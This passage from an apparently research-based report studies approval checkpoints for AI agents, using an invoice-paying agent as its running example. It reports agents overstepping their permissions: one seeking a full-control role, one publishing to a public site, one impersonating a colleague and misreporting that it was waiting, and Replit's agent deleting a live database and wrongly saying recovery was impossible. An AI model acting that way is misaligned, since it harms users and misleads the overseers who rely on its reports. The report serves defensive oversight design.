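The most dramatic case of a silent change has the weakest evidence. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot to grade another model's answers and measured how strongly its preferences carried over from one kind of task to another. All eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect. All eight in June showed exactly none, which Liu attributes to a silent update. But the requests went through a reseller, and when Liu repeated the test through another service on 27 June, the strong effect returned. A fault in the earlier June runs seems at least as likely as a model that changed and then changed back.

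It is therefore well established that hosted models change without notice, and there is reasonable evidence that even a dated snapshot can behave differently after some months. None of these studies examined whether an agent asks for approval less often or requests riskier actions. The Claude Code case comes closest, because the agent's choice of tools did change.

### What past approvals are evidence of

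Suppose the furniture company's finance manager has approved 300 payments, and the year-end audit finds that all were correct. If the agent's true error rate were *p*, the chance of 300 correct payments in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That falls below 5% once *p* reaches 1%, so the manager can be fairly confident that the agent gets fewer than one payment in a hundred wrong.

But this confidence applies to the configuration (the model, prompt, tools and settings) that made the 300 payments. After a change, the record is only indirect evidence. It may still be good evidence if the vendor fixed a typo in the system prompt, but much weaker if the vendor swapped the model.

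The company would also struggle to build such a record. At eleven invoices a month, 300 payments take more than two years. Providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general availability, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies. Even in eighteen months the company would make only 198 payments, too few for the manager to rule out an error rate of 1.5%. A small business can't develop much trust in one configuration by watching it work, so it has to test the configuration or accept the judgement of someone who has.

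A standing permission, such as an "always allow" click, makes the problem worse because it applies to every later configuration of the agent unless it specifies the one it was meant for.

### Tying a permission to a configuration

The first step is to pin a model snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, lists failure to pin as a defect because the program's behaviour can change while its source code stays the same. The remedy is to name the snapshot, record it with each run and change it only through the normal process for changing software. Pinning protects against an alias being moved to a different snapshot, but it would not have prevented the three changes to Claude Code.

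The second step is therefore to record a fingerprint of the whole configuration. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from any file or text, and the code changes if a single character does. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes an inventory for banks that records each agent's model and version, its tools, a hash of its system prompt and the other systems it depends on. Only agents with the status "validated" in the inventory can run, and a change in the base model or an alarm about an agent's behaviour can change that status automatically. The paper tests the design only in a simulation with 17 agents.

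The same idea works for individual permissions. If the finance manager decides, after some good months, to let the agent make small payments by itself, the harness could store this:

> The agent may pay up to €5,000 to suppliers already in the ledger without asking, unless something about the invoice is unusual. The finance manager gave this approval on 2 June. It is valid for the model snapshot of 14 April with high reasoning effort, harness 3.2, system prompt 9f2c, payment tool c41a and memory rules 07be.

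Before each payment, the harness computes the agent's current fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. For tools, it should hash the description that the server actually sends, since the registry keeps no versions. If an agent takes notes, hashing them would change its fingerprint every day, so it is more practical to hash the rules for what the agent may save and read, and to log the notes themselves. The fingerprint doesn't detect changes on someone else's computer, such as a payment service that alters its code but keeps the same description. It also identifies only the agent that has permission, and tying an approval to one exact payment is a separate problem.

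The third step is to suspend or tighten the permission when the fingerprint no longer matches. The agent can keep working during a suspension by going back to asking about each payment. But if every small change brought back every prompt, people would soon be approving by reflex again, so the response should depend on what changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest a similar grading for what providers owe the public: a logged disclosure when any component changes, updated documentation when behaviour drifts measurably, and a full re-evaluation when capability shifts. At the furniture company, a reworded calendar tool might only need a log entry, while a new model snapshot would suspend the agent's right to pay without asking but still let it read the ledger and draft emails.

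### Rerunning the tests

Before restoring a suspended permission, someone has to check whether the new configuration still justifies it. Engineers do this with a regression set, a fixed collection of test cases that they rerun after every change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a version for companies that use hosted models. The company writes down what the model must do, with thresholds, and groups its test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A gate blocks the update if any group falls short. In the paper's example, code that works with a database has to pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output has to be correctly formatted every time, and security checks allow no violations.

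Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Security-related code stayed mostly stable between models while structured output often broke, a difference that an overall score would have obscured. The trial was small, and they admit that they set the thresholds by intuition. They also couldn't say how many repetitions are enough, since the same prompt sometimes passed on one run and failed on the next.

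For agents that can either act or ask, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, offer a simple measure of drift between one version and the next:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request drawn from the work the agent normally gets, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* chooses for it, such as acting, asking a person or declining. *D* is the probability that the next version chooses a different kind of outcome, estimated in practice by the share of cases in the regression set whose outcome changed.

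Suppose the furniture company's regression set has 500 past and invented invoices, including duplicates, unentered credit notes and changed bank details. The old configuration paid 440 of them and asked about 60. After an update, the results look like this:

| | New version pays | New version asks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version paid | 440 | 0 |
| Old version asked | 12 | 48 |

Twelve outcomes changed, so *D* = 12/500 = 0.024. At eleven invoices a month, the agent would now pay about three a year without asking, if the test cases resemble the real ones. But the old version asked only 60 questions, and the new one dropped 12 of them, or 20%, all in cases where the manager's judgement was supposed to count.

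Some of the 12 could be due to chance, because a model can answer the same request differently on two occasions. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart, the answers differed 1.2% of the time for one model, 2.5% for another and 14.4% for a third. A *D* of 0.024 is within that range. The remedy is to run the old version twice and measure how much it differs from itself, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls a null test.

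All 12 changes were from asking to paying. If the changes were due to chance alone, each would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of all 12 going towards paying would be (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 4,000. So the update very probably increased this agent's tendency to pay, even though the total amount of change is unremarkable. Anyone who reports *D* should report the two directions separately.

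*D* also misses many changes. If the old version paid Northfield Timber the correct €16,100 and the new one pays €18,400, *D* stays the same because both versions "pay". Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and say the measure needs a separate check on whether the answers are right. They also recommend testing each update on both old and new cases.

### What "no change" rules out

If the company instead runs 300 cases and nothing changes, the true rate of change is probably below 1%, by the same calculation as for the 300 clean payments. But an update that altered the outcome of one request in 200 would go undetected in a 300-case test 22% of the time. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 cases with no changes.

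The limit is much looser for the cases the agent should ask about, which matter most. If they make up 12% of the 300, as in the larger set, there are only 36 of them, and finding no change in those 36 is compatible with a loss of up to 8% of the agent's questions. It therefore makes sense to fill the set with difficult invoices, even though *D* then no longer estimates how often outcomes will change in everyday work.

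Rewording old cases adds less evidence than the number of cases suggests. Kaplan asks each test question in six wordings but counts the six as one, because the answers tend to agree. Three hundred cases made by wording 50 invoices six ways are worth closer to 50 cases, so finding no change in them rules out only change rates above about 6%.

An agent's reasoning setting can also affect whether a test detects a change. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan used small open models and induced the drift deliberately, so the result may not carry over to updates by providers. It is still a good reason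 to test an agent at every reasoning setting it may run at, especially since Anthropic's first change to Claude Code was to that setting.

### Releasing slowly and watching

A new configuration that passes the tests can still fail in use, so it should be released gradually. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely, and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable. It also promised to run broad evaluations on every change to the system prompt and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. These measures fit the causes it found, but it has published no results from them yet.

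Gradual release works best for a provider with many users, where a fault that affects one session in a thousand will soon show up. The furniture company has only eleven invoices a month, but it can run the new configuration alongside the old one for a month with the payment tool disconnected, and compare what the two would have paid. This comparison would catch little more than the most obvious failures.

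The remaining step is to look for changes that nobody has announced. Checking the probabilities behind the model's answers, as in the survey of 189 endpoints, is cheap but works only if the provider reveals them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the answers. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two replies. With randomness turned down, even a tiny change in the model can change its reply to such a prompt. The user sends these prompts at intervals and compares the replies with earlier ones. In tests on models with small, known changes, B3IT did about as well as methods that use the probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only answers.

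Such a detector should not determine permissions by itself, because it also reacts to changes that make no practical difference. It is better used to trigger the regression set, with payments held while the set runs. It also tests only the model. Someone testing the API every hour in March and April 2026 would have missed the problems in Claude Code, so the test prompts need to go through the whole agent as well.

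### Cost, retirement and better versions

This testing is expensive. Running 500 cases three times for each of six changes in seven weeks takes 9,000 agent runs. Staff time is a smaller problem, because staff need to read only the cases that *D* singles out, 12 in the example. Chishti and colleagues list the cost among their unsolved problems. The testing makes sense for a bank, but hardly for a furniture maker with 130 invoices a year, whose regression set would be nearly four times its annual workload. For small customers, the company that sells the invoice agent is better placed to run the tests, since one set could serve all of them, and it could publish the results with each version.

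Snapshots also don't last. Facchini compared the notice providers promise before withdrawing a model with the notice they gave. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models in its documentation, but the snapshot in Facchini's study got three. Mistral also promised six months for one of its models and gave three. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google states no minimum for stable versions. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to its successor, eight weeks after releasing it. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model. Even Anthropic's promise about pinned versions, the one with the fewest caveats, doesn't cover routing, safety filters, infrastructure or default settings.

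Pinning is still worthwhile because it usually lets a company know in advance when the model will change. Three months is enough to run a regression set on the successor and compare the two versions, but not to build up a new record of live payments, so the successor should begin with fewer permissions than the old version ended with. A company that needs more stability can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it, but it would have to maintain the model and might have to accept a weaker one.

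The strongest objection is that an update may make the agent safer, in which case suspending permissions and delaying the release keep the less safe version in use. For example, when Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the code that had contained the 26 March bug and enough of the surrounding code, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Abbas and colleagues therefore say that a nonzero *D* is only a list of requests to inspect, not a failure in itself.

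An update that makes the agent ask for approval more often can usually take effect at once, as long as the extra questions don't overwhelm the approver. If an update makes it ask less often, somebody should first read the cases it would no longer ask about. For example, the new version might pay twelve invoices without asking. Nine of these might be improvements, because the agent has learned to find the delivery note itself. But if the other three would go to bank accounts that had changed the week before, the manager should keep the permission suspended.

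## Where should the checkpoint sit when the agent chooses its own steps?

Even an agent that never changes chooses its own steps, so the furniture company's finance manager cannot know in advance which ones to hold for approval. The safest place for a checkpoint is just before the agent does something the company can't undo, whatever steps led there. Approving the plan beforehand helps people correct misunderstandings early, but the evidence is against relying on that alone.

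### Why a list of risky actions falls short

Teams usually start by listing the actions that need approval. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives typical criteria. Deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always need approval because they are irreversible. Other actions deserve more scrutiny if they are expensive, affect other people, or are new in this setting, and the agent should ask if it is unsure what the user meant. But someone has to turn these sensible criteria into rules for particular tools, and the agent may use a tool the rules don't mention.

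Suppose the manager's rule holds every call to the payment tool. The agent also has a browser, which it uses to look up delivery notes. If the payment tool returns an error, the agent could pay the invoice without calling the tool again. It could log in to the bank's website and make the transfer there, or add the invoice to the accounting package's payment run, which pays automatically on the last Friday of each month.

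In a similar case inside Anthropic, a coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full control of the account. Anthropic's automated approver blocked both actions. Few people listing dangerous substitutes for an internal drive would have thought of a code-sharing site.

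Steps that pass individually can also add up to a loss. The standing permission lets the agent pay up to €5,000 to suppliers already in the ledger. Suppose somebody posing as Northfield Timber emails a new account number, and the agent reads the email, updates Northfield's record and pays €4,600 to the new account. Each step passes because reading is harmless, the manager can reverse the record change, and the payment is under the limit and appears to go to a known supplier. If the agent splits the €18,400 invoice into four such payments, all four pass. The permission excludes unusual invoices, but that only helps if the agent or the harness notices that something is unusual.

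*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An approver who saw only the message would have seen an ordinary question to a colleague.

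Rules work better when they describe effects instead of tools. The furniture company could hold for approval any change to a supplier's bank details and any money leaving by any route, and keep a running total for each supplier so that four small payments count as one large one. The harness can enforce such rules only on routes it controls, so the company should also limit what the agent can reach, for example by withholding the bank password so that the agent can't pay through the website.

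A list of what is allowed also fails more safely than a list of what is forbidden. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which users can list the websites that the browsing agent may visit. The agent has to ask before it opens any other site, including one that nobody foresaw. This means users get more prompts.

### Four places to stop the agent

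A checkpoint can sit before the work starts, before each action, at the edge of a closed-off area where the agent works, or before anyone uses the finished result.

| Place | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before the work starts | A misunderstood goal, a bad approach, missing limits | Whatever the agent finds out or changes later, and a good plan carried out badly |
| Each action, before it runs | A single dangerous command or payment, if the approver notices it | Harm spread over several harmless steps, and more and more as attention fades |
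| The edge of a sandbox or draft area | Attempts to reach outside, including by routes nobody listed | Errors inside the area, and misuse of any connection left open |
| The finished result, before release | Duplicates, omissions and wrong totals across the whole job | Effects that have already escaped, and errors that look right |

At the furniture company, the agent could work on a copy of the ledger, write emails as drafts and enter payments at the bank without releasing them. The manager would then see the eleven payments together, and might notice two to the same supplier. With eleven separate prompts, the manager would probably have forgotten the first of those two payments by the time the second came up. However, if the agent misunderstood which month's invoices to pay, the manager would find out only when all the work was done.

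That delay matters because errors tend to enter early. In 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that half the faults entered in the first 18% of the run. The typical gap between a fault and its visible symptom was about two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents go wrong, but they do suggest that a check partway through these runs would have had errors to find.

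Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when an agent should stop for the user to check its work. They watched eight people use agents and found that when something went wrong, the person typically confirmed that the result was off, searched the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything after that point. A few people either never found the mistake or fixed the result themselves. Each check takes time, but more frequent checks shorten the search and reduce the work to redo.

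The method uses the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time each part of the sequence needs, and works backwards from the end to find where to place checks so that the expected total time is lowest. In one example, the agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the method places checks after the second and third steps but not between the last two.

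The team then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent at shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with an assumed success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step, so such an agent would finish a whole task without error about a third of the time (0.875⁸ is 34%). Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated stops and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the calculated stops. These stops reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

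These efficiency results apply only partly to safety. The method assumes that a person who checks a wrong step always recognises it, and participants had an error to find in six of their seven trials. It also measures only time, so it would not count a transfer to a fraudster as worse than a wrong pizza topping. The paper suggests adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

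A person can play a different role at each stage of a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work with it, a consultant gives it feedback and direction, an approver signs off on certain actions, and an observer watches. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision separate from the agent's ability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. The finance manager could be an observer while the agent reads the inbox, a consultant on the plan and an approver for the payments.

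### What approving a plan achieves

GitLab, which sells tools for software development, advises customers to put their main checkpoint on the agent's plan, because by the time the agent has written code, its approach and assumptions are built in and reviewers rarely reverse them. GitLab also recommends light checks on small, reversible changes, because teams find ways around checks that are equally heavy for every change. It offers no measurements to support this advice.

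People may pay more attention to plans than to single permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission prompts. A plan comes once, describes the work in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has opinions about. The difference doesn't show that people are better at catching harmful plans, since a developer may reject a plan for using the wrong code library. Still, users who approved plans by reflex would not reject 39% of them.

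Participants in the *Magentic-UI* study also liked plans. The system shows the user an editable list of steps, and the agent starts only after the user accepts it. If the agent later decides it needs a new plan, the user has to approve that too. Many of the 12 participants edited the first plan, mostly to add preferences, such as where to look. Some were frustrated when the agent didn't take up their changes.

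Once people have worked on a plan, they may rely on it too much. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed checked the plan instead of the code. One looked only at the plan and the end result, and didn't care what the agent did in between. But another had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone, because it would make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one.

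The most direct test gives little support to plan approval as a safeguard. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. An agent drafted a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both and some neither. After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the agent to give a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one.

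Editing the plan made no difference to calibration overall, which was about 50% in every group, the same as chance. But 75% to 97% of judgements were calibrated in the three tasks where the agent's plan was sound, compared with 3% to 27% in the three where it was flawed. Most people therefore trusted the flawed plans, which is more worrying because those plans were for the high-risk tasks.

Editing also lowered the average quality of the plans slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. People made perfect plans worse, though they improved one with a structural error. Involvement in planning raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

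Approving a plan doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. In one task, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases when nobody could correct its actions and in 22% to 23% when people could. Across all tasks, even perfect plans led to a correct outcome only about two-thirds of the time. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards, so newer agents would probably follow plans better, but there is less reason to think people have become better at spotting flaws in plausible plans.

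Plan approval is therefore a good way to agree on the goal and the limits. The manager might add "subtract credit notes" and "ask me if a supplier's bank details have changed this year" to the plan. But the manager cannot approve a response to an email that the agent has not yet read, so the payments need a separate checkpoint.

### When is a pause worth its cost?

Stopping for approval costs something every time, and prevents a loss only when the request is wrong and the approver notices. Let *p* be the probability that a request is wrong, *L* the loss that the company could not recover, *c* the catch rate, and *k* the cost of asking, which covers the approver's time, the interruption and the delay. Without a pause, the expected loss is *pL*. With a pause, the company pays *k* and still loses *p*(1 − *c*)*L* on average. The pause pays if

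*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, each wrong payment permanently loses €5,000, and each approval request costs €20. If the approver catches 13.6% of wrong requests, as Anthropic's testers did, an approval request saves €13.60 on average, less than it costs. At a catch rate of 60%, it saves €60. The break-even catch rate is 20%. A company that can't raise its catch rate should request approval only for larger sums. At 13.6%, a request saves more than it costs once the possible loss exceeds about €7,350, and at 60% once it exceeds about €1,670.

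The loss is often smaller than the payment. If the agent overpays Northfield by €2,300 because it missed the credit note, Northfield will probably refund the money or credit it against the next order. If the agent sends €4,600 to a fraudster, the company may never get it back. A rule based only on the amount paid would hold the Northfield payment and let the one to the fraudster through.

The formula treats each request separately, but prompts compete for the same attention. Suppose an approver at a larger company catches 60% of wrong requests when there is only one a day, and each further prompt lowers the rate for all of that day's prompts by a quarter of a point. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell at about that pace over a session. With *n* prompts a day and the other figures unchanged, the catch rate is 0.60 − 0.0025(*n* − 1), and the day's gain in euros is

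*n* × (100*c* − 20).

The gain peaks at about €1,620 a day with 80 prompts, then falls to €1,230 with 120 and to zero with 161. With 120 prompts, each one still saves about €10 more than it costs, so someone judging them one by one would keep them all, even though removing forty would gain the company €390 a day. The 81st prompt gains €20 by itself, but it makes each of the other 80 worth 25 cents less, which cancels the gain.

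Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which several agents share one person. An agent that lacks a fact can search the records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. They proved that no method of ranking questions based only on each agent's own situation always gives the best order, because answering one question delays the answers to the others. They also showed that an agent with other work left can do better by asking earlier, since the person can reply while it works.

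Their model also covers when to stop searching. If the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after one failed search and 10% after two. An agent looking for a missing delivery note should therefore search once or twice and then ask, and it can withdraw the question if the note turns up before it gets a reply.

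In 864 simulated cases, a policy based on how much pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask a person. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, an assumption that fits questions about missing facts much better than requests for approval.

*Ask Less, Ask Better (2026)* caps the number of questions per session and penalizes demanding or avoidable questions more heavily. A shopping agent, for example, should ask for a customer's unstated size but read the price from the product page. Likewise, the invoice agent should ask the manager whether Northfield changed banks but look up Northfield's balance in the ledger. A cap is riskier when the agent needs permission than when it needs a fact. If the agent runs out of questions before the last payment, the harness should leave that payment unsent.

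### Making mistakes cheaper to undo

The company can also lower the loss, which helps even when the approver is inattentive. The table gives the average saving from one pause when 2% of requests are wrong. A pause costs €20, so asking for approval isn't worthwhile when the saving is below that.

| Unrecoverable loss | Saving at a 13.6% catch rate | Saving at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | €1.36 | €6 |
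| €5,000 | €13.60 | €60 |
| €50,000 | €136 | €600 |

Undo, staging and spending limits all move actions up this table. If the bank holds each payment until five o'clock and lets the manager cancel it, a mistake found by then costs almost nothing. Staging means preparing actions without letting them take effect, as with draft emails and unreleased payments, so that one review also replaces eleven interruptions. A spending limit caps the damage from mistakes that nobody notices, if it applies to the total over a week or month and not only to single payments.

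Anthropic relied on the same idea when it graded the harm done in real sessions. On its scale, a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10.

Undo has limits, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimated that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also doesn't reverse its outside effects, so an agent that doesn't remember paying an invoice may pay it again.

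Payment systems normally prevent duplicate payments by giving each request a unique key and ignoring repeats. But the agent writes a new request each time, so the key may change too. The harness should therefore build the key from something the agent can't reword, such as the supplier and invoice number.

Dhanorkar and Passi list database erasures by Replit's coding agent among the irreversible errors that agents have made in production. In the best-known one, in July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to change nothing without permission. That instruction was only text in the conversation, and the agent could change live data without passing a checkpoint. Nobody could undo the deletion itself, but Lemkin recovered the data from an earlier saved version, after the agent had reported that this was impossible. Replit responded by separating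 development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistakes during development would no longer affect real data.

### Who decides that it is time to ask?

A fixed rule in the harness is the most predictable option, and the company can test it like any other software. Its weakness is that the same action may be harmless in one place and serious in another. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy a plane ticket.

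Magentic-UI's "action guard" combines fixed rules with a second model. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Actions labelled "always", such as uploading a file, need the user's approval, while those labelled "never", such as scrolling, go ahead without it. For actions labelled "maybe", such as clicking, a separate language model decides whether the user needs to approve. This limits the model's judgement to cases that a rule can't settle, but a developer's wrong label still goes unchecked.

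A few of the study's 12 participants wanted to approve risky actions such as payments, emails or subscriptions. Six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to reverse. Several disliked having to approve a new plan right after requesting the change themselves. An explicit request could count as approval of that change, which would save a prompt. Four participants wanted a third option besides yes and no.

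The agent can also decide when to ask for approval. It has information that isn't available to any outside rule, such as that two delivery notes disagree or that the instructions are ambiguous. But the misunderstanding that causes an error can also keep the agent from asking. For example, an agent that mistakes the fraudster's email for a genuine message from Northfield sees no reason to ask about it.

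*Magentic-UI* tells its agent to ask for help only after its other attempts have failed. Its developers tested this on 162 difficult research questions, with a second language model playing the user. When this simulated user had extra information about the task, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, and the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. When the simulated user was a stronger model without extra information, the agent asked in 4.3% of tasks and got 42.6% right. Part of the gain came from the simulated user supplying an answer when the agent had none. These results show that a few questions can be useful when the user knows more than the agent, but they don't show that the agent asks before it does something harmful.

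### Do models know when to ask?

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested this directly with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. An agent that asks "Which of the two reports do you mean?" needs information, while one that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" needs permission even if it knows every fact.

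Ninety-six of the scenarios form pairs meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent would either move a picture to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and ten models answered each one five times.

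The models agreed with the students' majority answer in 50.6% to 73.4% of cases. Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that looks only for certain words, such as risky-sounding ones. It agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so a high agreement score doesn't prove attention to what matters. The models' answers moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of the pairs.

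Models responded most strongly to whether the user had asked for the action. When the user had not, they went ahead 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model. Higher stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, and visibility to other people had little effect. In cases where the students wanted the agent to stop, the most cautious model still acted 20% of the time and the least cautious 59%.

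Wording also affected how often models acted. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, and one model's rate of acting varied by 52.5 points across them. The steadiest model's rate varied by 4.2 points.

The most important result for checkpoints is that every model asked less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. The tasks used the same 48 scenarios as the judgements, with simulated tools and an explicit option to ask the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user in only 4.2% of its tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40% to 6.7%. The two settings differed in several ways, including that the tasks didn't mention permission, so nobody knows which difference caused the drop. Even so, a company shouldn't rely on a model's answer about when it would check with the manager to predict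 when it will.

When agents did ask, a plain yes often didn't settle what they should do. Pochampally answered every question with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then acted 97.5% of the time after simple requests for permission, 65% when the question offered an alternative, and 33% when the question was about timing. If the invoice agent asks "Shall I pay Northfield now or wait for the credit note?", clicking yes doesn't tell it which to do.

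Clear rules closed most of the gap. When three of the models had written policies that settled each case, they scored between 97.3% and 100% on accuracy averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. "Ask before paying an account whose details changed in the last 90 days" is therefore a much better instruction than "be careful with payments", but the harness should also enforce a limit this important.

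The benchmark's scenarios are invented, and the students often disagreed, with only 79 unanimous labels. In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, something else changed as well. When Pochampally removed those pairs, the effect of higher stakes fell from 42 to 12 points for one model but rose for two others, so the differences between features are uncertain. These weaknesses are less likely to explain the drop in asking, which appeared in all ten models.

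### How often deployed agents stop to ask

In practice, agents do stop on their own. According to Cosmic, a software company, Anthropic's February 2026 study found that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. The clarification figure doesn't measure how often the agent asked before a dangerous step. Still, a rise in questions on complex work is desirable, because complex instructions leave more unspecified.

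Teaching a model which questions it can answer by research and which only the user can answer is one of the harder unsolved problems, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*. An agent that never asks will misread what people want, but asking about everything removes most of its usefulness.

*AuthorizationBench* (2026), which Pochampally summarises, measured the second kind of failure on 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The tested agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and more often under ordinary pressure to finish the work than under attacks hidden in what they read. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often. Asking may prevent overstepping, or more cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

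## What must the approver see to catch a wrong answer that looks right?

An agent can stop for approval at the right moment and still present a mistake. The approver can catch it only if something on the screen would look different if the work were correct, and most of what approvers see today would not. A silent defect is an error in finished work that passes the visible checks. In the most direct test so far, programmers found and fixed about two in five silent defects.

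### What 36 programmers missed

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when to submit it. Code had to pass automatic checks before submission, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

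Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). After each task they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement, and in 34 of the 43 misses (79%) they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. After they saw the results of their first three solutions, halfway through, their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

One of the defects was in the agent's program for working out what each member of a club owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The program correctly added up the approved charges and ignored the cancelled ones, but it also ignored refunds, which it should have subtracted. A member who paid €40 and got €40 back would show a total of €40 instead of zero.

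Rerunning the program on the example supplied with the task may not reveal this. A more careful approver might add a cancelled charge and see that the total stays the same. That checks a real requirement, but the program already handles cancellations correctly. Adding a charge and an equal refund is a better test, because the agent's program and a correct one would give different totals. The furniture company's invoice total has the same problem. Every figure the agent used is correct, but the total is too high because it leaves out the credit note.

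Nine of the twelve people who got the refund defect caught it, but only one in twelve caught a defect in a program meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's version also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven became one. Any example with a clear overlap or a clear gap would still come out right. Across the six defects, the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5.

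### Where the checking broke down

The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Only six attempts relied on the compulsory checks alone, so laziness explains few of the misses. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In five others, they saw the proof but misread it.

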